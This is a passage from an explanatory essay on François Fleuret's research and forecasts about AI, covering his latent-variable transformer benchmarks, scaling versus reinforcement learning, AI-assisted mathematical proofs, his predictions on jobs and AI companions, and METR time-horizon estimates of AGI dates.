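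Fleuret tested this on rows of underscores, each with a block of one repeated letter at a varying position and scattered exclamation marks. When the encoder could pass on at most 1/64 of a bit per token, the model did not use the latent variables. At 1/8 of a bit, it used them to set the block's position, and at one bit, it also used them for the exclamation marks. At eight bits, the encoder passed on everything and the model produced garbage.

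He then trained models of 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch. The most realistic test used 8 billion parameters, a trillion tokens and a limit of half a bit. Because scores jump around during training, Fleuret also averaged them over its last third. The scores below are percentages:

| Benchmark | Ordinary, final | Free, final | Ordinary, average | Free, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
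| Programming (HumanEval+) | 26.8 | 29.9 | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 42.8 | 44.0 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 59.2 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 70.7 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 24.8 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 22.7 |

The encoder adds about 3% to the computation, so these are good results for so little extra computation. Fleuret also used training settings that others had tuned for the ordinary model, which if anything put his own at a disadvantage. But the gains are small. On HumanEval+, his model solved five more of the 164 problems. His talk slides also include a run with a one-bit limit, which did even better at school mathematics (34.7%) but slightly worse than the ordinary model on HumanEval+. He reports a single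 run per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The same experiments also show that scale alone still brings large gains. When Fleuret raised the training data from 200 billion tokens to a trillion, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's score in school mathematics rose from 8.6% to 32.1%. The new architecture added one more percentage point. Training on five times the data takes far more resources than the 3% extra computation the new architecture needs, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but nothing here suggests that architecture has overtaken data as the main source of progress. Fleuret finds it "unclear" how well the method will work at very large scale.

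Fleuret writes in the paper's conclusion that the project aims to do in latent space what reasoning models do with chains of thought, and that combining the two is promising. The project only partly addresses the Idiap list, however, because its latent variables are themselves discrete and its models handle only text.

### Between LeCun and the optimists

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that merely enlarging language models would not produce human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Fleuret's third and fourth conclusions support the same view, but the two differ over what to do next. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, LeCun wants systems that can cope with the messy physical world instead of just manipulating the symbols of language. Judging by the term "multi-modal", Fleuret wants that too, but he starts from the language model and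 modifies it.

Most academics seem to share the doubt about scaling. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post that quotes the result, gives the sample as 475 AI experts. The phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. By then, companies were already training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and the training strengthens whatever worked. One respondent could have counted that as a current approach and another as something new. Fleuret's synthetic data and self-play could also be counted either way, so it isn't obvious how he would have answered.

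Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were much more hopeful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Barfield interviewed, suspects that people who believe in current techniques are more likely to join the companies scaling them. If so, this self-selection will make surveyed academics more doubtful and company leaders more hopeful. Fleuret has ties to both academia and industry.

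Optimists argue, with good reason, that a limit on human text need not limit progress, because reinforcement learning produces its own training material and developers can keep scaling by doing more of it. Fleuret accepts most of this, since it is close to what he means by self-play, but he disagrees with them mainly about architecture.

### Scale or new training?

If Fleuret is right about data, much of the recent improvement in language models should come from new kinds of training, especially where a computer can check the answers. The clearest published comparison comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it further trained a finished language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without enlarging the model or showing it human-written solutions. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

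It did depend on both, though. The original model had already been trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. Meta's CWM, a 32-billion-parameter programming model from 2025, had about 13 trillion tokens of ordinary training before its final reinforcement learning, which added 172 billion, or just over 1% of the total. Yang Yue and his colleagues also found in 2025 that, given enough attempts at each problem, models without this extra training often solved more problems than models with it. On that evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. But they tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their finding can't establish what produced the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Imperatrice reported. Companies have been enlarging models and extending this training at the same time, and they rarely publish enough for outsiders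 to separate their effects.

The proof fits Fleuret's view of data better than his view of architecture. Mathematics is ideal for training without human text, because problems are plentiful and a program can check the answers. But the model produced the proof by reasoning in discrete tokens, so whatever "continuous reasoning" would add, a model can evidently do research mathematics without it. A better test would be a task that involves few words and whose result a program can't check, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine by sight and touch.

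## How soon he expects new capabilities

Fleuret is more willing to name the capabilities AI lacks than to predict when it will have them. The closest he has come to a timetable was in September 2021, when he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning* that the path for technical development "seems clear for a 5-10y horizon". He listed five lines of work: larger models and hardware, self-training, "foundation models" that pick up a task from few or no examples, unfamiliar situations and causality, and safety and interpretability.

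Fleuret thought he could foresee what researchers would work on over the next five to ten years. He didn't write that they would finish any of it by 2031, and his list doesn't include human-level AI. Models were also still limited at the time. The same slides report that GPT-3, given worked examples in the prompt, added two-digit numbers correctly every time but five-digit numbers only 9.3% of the time.

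The five-year end of his range has now passed, and the list holds up well as a description of what developers did, but less well as a guide to what they solved. Unfamiliar situations, causality, safety and interpretability were all still on the lists Fleuret showed in January 2023 and in 2024. By 2024 he had replaced "5-10y" with "medium term", and he gave no reason for dropping the number.

He has been more definite about the trend in computation. In 2021 he wrote that its growth "does not seem to slow down", and he repeated this in French in 2023 and 2024. As evidence he used OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, including a graph in which error falls smoothly as computation rises. That graph shows that more computation reduces error, but not that companies keep using more of it. A neighbouring slide has a more relevant chart, by Jaime Sevilla and his colleagues (2022), of the computation used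 to train 102 notable systems. It doubled every five to six months for most systems, but only every nine to ten months for the largest models. Sevilla and his colleagues thought this apparent slowdown might be noise.

Fleuret wrote in Le Temps in January 2023 that nothing suggested a slowdown in the technology. The evidence since then suggests he was right. By 2026, however, he thought the data peak had probably passed, which could slow progress.

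### Use, jobs and virtual friends

Both French talks open with the claim that recent generative models "seem to mark the beginning of an era of much wider use". This is a forecast about adoption, and a technology can spread without becoming more capable. The forecast came true quickly. ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

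Fleuret discussed the subject in three interviews with Swiss public broadcasting: "AI leaves the laboratory and enters a new era of use" on 15 February 2023, "10 years of artificial intelligence" on 27 March 2023, and "The rise of artificial intelligence: global deployment and challenges" on 11 February 2025. The titles concern deployment and history, and none includes a date for a future capability.

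His prediction about work is bolder. In Le Temps he expected, "at a minimum", the automation of many white-collar jobs, including editing, analysis, psychological support and graphic design. He had already listed "white collar job disruption" as an issue in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. But he did not say when this would happen or how many jobs it would affect, and automating a job could mean that software does many of its tasks or that the employer no longer needs anyone to do it. In the first sense, automation had already begun, since he mentions people around him using ChatGPT to draft delicate emails.

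Fleuret's most confident forecast is about loneliness and doesn't require AGI. In *Le règne de l'IA*, a late-2024 feature in the University of Geneva's magazine, Monnet and Vos quote him as saying that virtual friends could take off spectacularly. He imagines a Formula 1 fan whose artificial companions know everything about the sport but hide it to avoid humiliating him. He then "guarantees" a social problem like that of Japan's hikikomori, people who cut themselves off from society, sometimes for years. In a 2025 survey by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of teenagers said they had tried an AI companion. That supports his prediction that virtual friends could become popular, but it doesn't show that they cause people to withdraw from society.

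### Finding and citing web pages

In the mid-2023 interview in Nota, Fleuret made two forecasts specific enough to check. The first concerns ChatGPT's unreliability about facts. He saw no technical reason why connecting it to web search couldn't begin within months. ChatGPT already summarised well any text it was given, so it only had to learn to combine what it found with what it wrote, and to cite the source. If it managed this within "let's say two years", he would be infinitely less surprised than he was by what it could already do.

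This was a safe forecast, because such products already existed. Fleuret mentions the release of Auto-GPT at the end of March, so the interview took place between then and the July–August issue. On 7 February, Microsoft had launched a Bing chatbot that searched the web and cited its sources. OpenAI announced a browsing plug-in for ChatGPT on 23 March, initially for a small group of testers, and opened it to paying subscribers in May. It switched browsing off in early July because the program sometimes reproduced the full text of a page on request, then restored it in late September. A dedicated search function followed in October 2024 and reached free users that December. By then Fleuret was telling Monnet and Vos that ChatGPT could look things up on the internet.

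Fleuret was right that citing sources needed no breakthrough, but citing the right ones turned out to be much harder. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. The tools got more than 60% of the answers wrong.

### Teaching humanity something new

In his second forecast, Fleuret said that teaching humanity things it doesn't know "seems more complicated". He compared this to Multivac, the giant computer in Isaac Asimov's stories that people ask their hardest questions.

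His remark makes sense only for programs like ChatGPT, which answer questions in words. In his January 2023 talk he had said that AI can do some tasks that people can't do properly, and his example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition its typical error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Biologists had therefore already learned a great deal from AlphaFold.

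Even for language models, the first results came soon. In December 2023 Google DeepMind described FunSearch, which had a language model write thousands of small programs and kept the ones that scored best. FunSearch found a larger solution than any previously known to a problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of arranging and counting things. Few people outside the field would have considered that comparable to Multivac, the supercomputer in Isaac Asimov's stories.

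The results of November 2026 are much harder to dismiss. One is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that, as Imperatrice reported, a mathematician found by working with Claude. The other is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found it on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a large body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the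 proof and understood it, so people have learned something from the machine, as Fleuret's phrase requires.

Fleuret's comparison of the two tasks was correct. ChatGPT could browse the web around the time he was speaking, while proofs of this importance took three more years and new training methods. He set no date, so the proofs don't show that his prediction was too slow. They do refute the claims that a language model can only rearrange what people already know and that "more complicated" meant decades away, but Fleuret made neither claim.

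Fleuret gave a harder version of the test in the later interview. When Monnet and Vos suggested that generative AI invents nothing for now, he answered that this was true up to a point. He mentioned AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself and rediscovered the openings that people use. He then described a "grail" for researchers, which is to give an AI all the science that existed before 1915, ask it for a theory, and see whether it produces anything like Einstein's general relativity.

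Proving a famous conjecture is easier than discovering relativity, because people have already stated precisely what the AI should prove and a program can check every step of the proof. Einstein had to find new concepts, and only observation could show whether they were right. Fleuret's test can't be used on a current model, because its training data contains so much about relativity. Developers would have to train a model from scratch on writing from before 1915, and there is far less of that than current models are trained on.

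### What the experts' surprise implies

Fleuret told Nota that five or ten years earlier, people had thought results like ChatGPT's would need a much more complex approach. The specialists he talked to were all very surprised.

He told Monnet and Vos that a similar shock came in 2012. The best programs had been stuck at an error rate of about 25% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Then three researchers in Toronto took the kind of network that LeCun had developed in the 1990s, made it 500 times larger, ran it on two graphics cards and cut the error rate to 15%. Fleuret compares this to someone suddenly running the 100 metres in 8.5 seconds when the record is 10. Nobody could have predicted the jump by extending the previous years' results. The graphics cards came from the video game industry, so an expert who knew only AI research would have missed part of the cause.

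Experts are sometimes too optimistic, but people remember the breakthroughs and forget the predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three Toronto researchers, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Eight years later Monnet and Vos quoted a head of radiology in Geneva, Pierre-Alexandre Poletti, who found AI a useful aid but said it did not replace the radiologist's work. Surprises like ChatGPT are a better reason to widen a forecast in both directions than to bring it forward.

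Expert forecasts of AI timelines are unstable. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. When they asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the 50% date was 2116.

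In Geneva in October 2024, LeCun said that within a decade or two everyone would carry assistants that were undoubtedly more intelligent than their owners. Fleuret appears in the magazine feature that reports this remark, but he gives no such date. No post by him on X has been found that gives a year or a probability for AGI, or that declines to give one, though one may exist.

### One trend, two dates

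Even people who agree completely about the pace of progress can disagree about when AGI will arrive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on tasks that mostly involve software. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, on an easier set of tasks. METR estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the number of months until it reached H hours would be

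t = 3.6 × log₂(H / 27)

Suppose one forecaster follows Google DeepMind's levels and calls a system "competent" once it can handle a month-long project, about 167 hours of work. Another uses OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" and requires year-long projects, or 2,000 hours. Neither definition specifies a number of hours, so both thresholds are assumptions. The last column uses METR's original 2025 estimate of a doubling every seven months.

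| Threshold for AGI | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| A year's work | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The two forecasters accept the same measurements, but their dates are 13 months apart, or more than two years apart with the slower doubling. Each date would be later if the forecaster required a system that succeeds nearly every time instead of half the time.

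The trend gives no date for AGI under some definitions. LeCun pointed out in Geneva that language models could rival lawyers in bar exams but couldn't clear the table or wash the dishes. A longer time horizon in software doesn't indicate when a machine will be able to do those chores.
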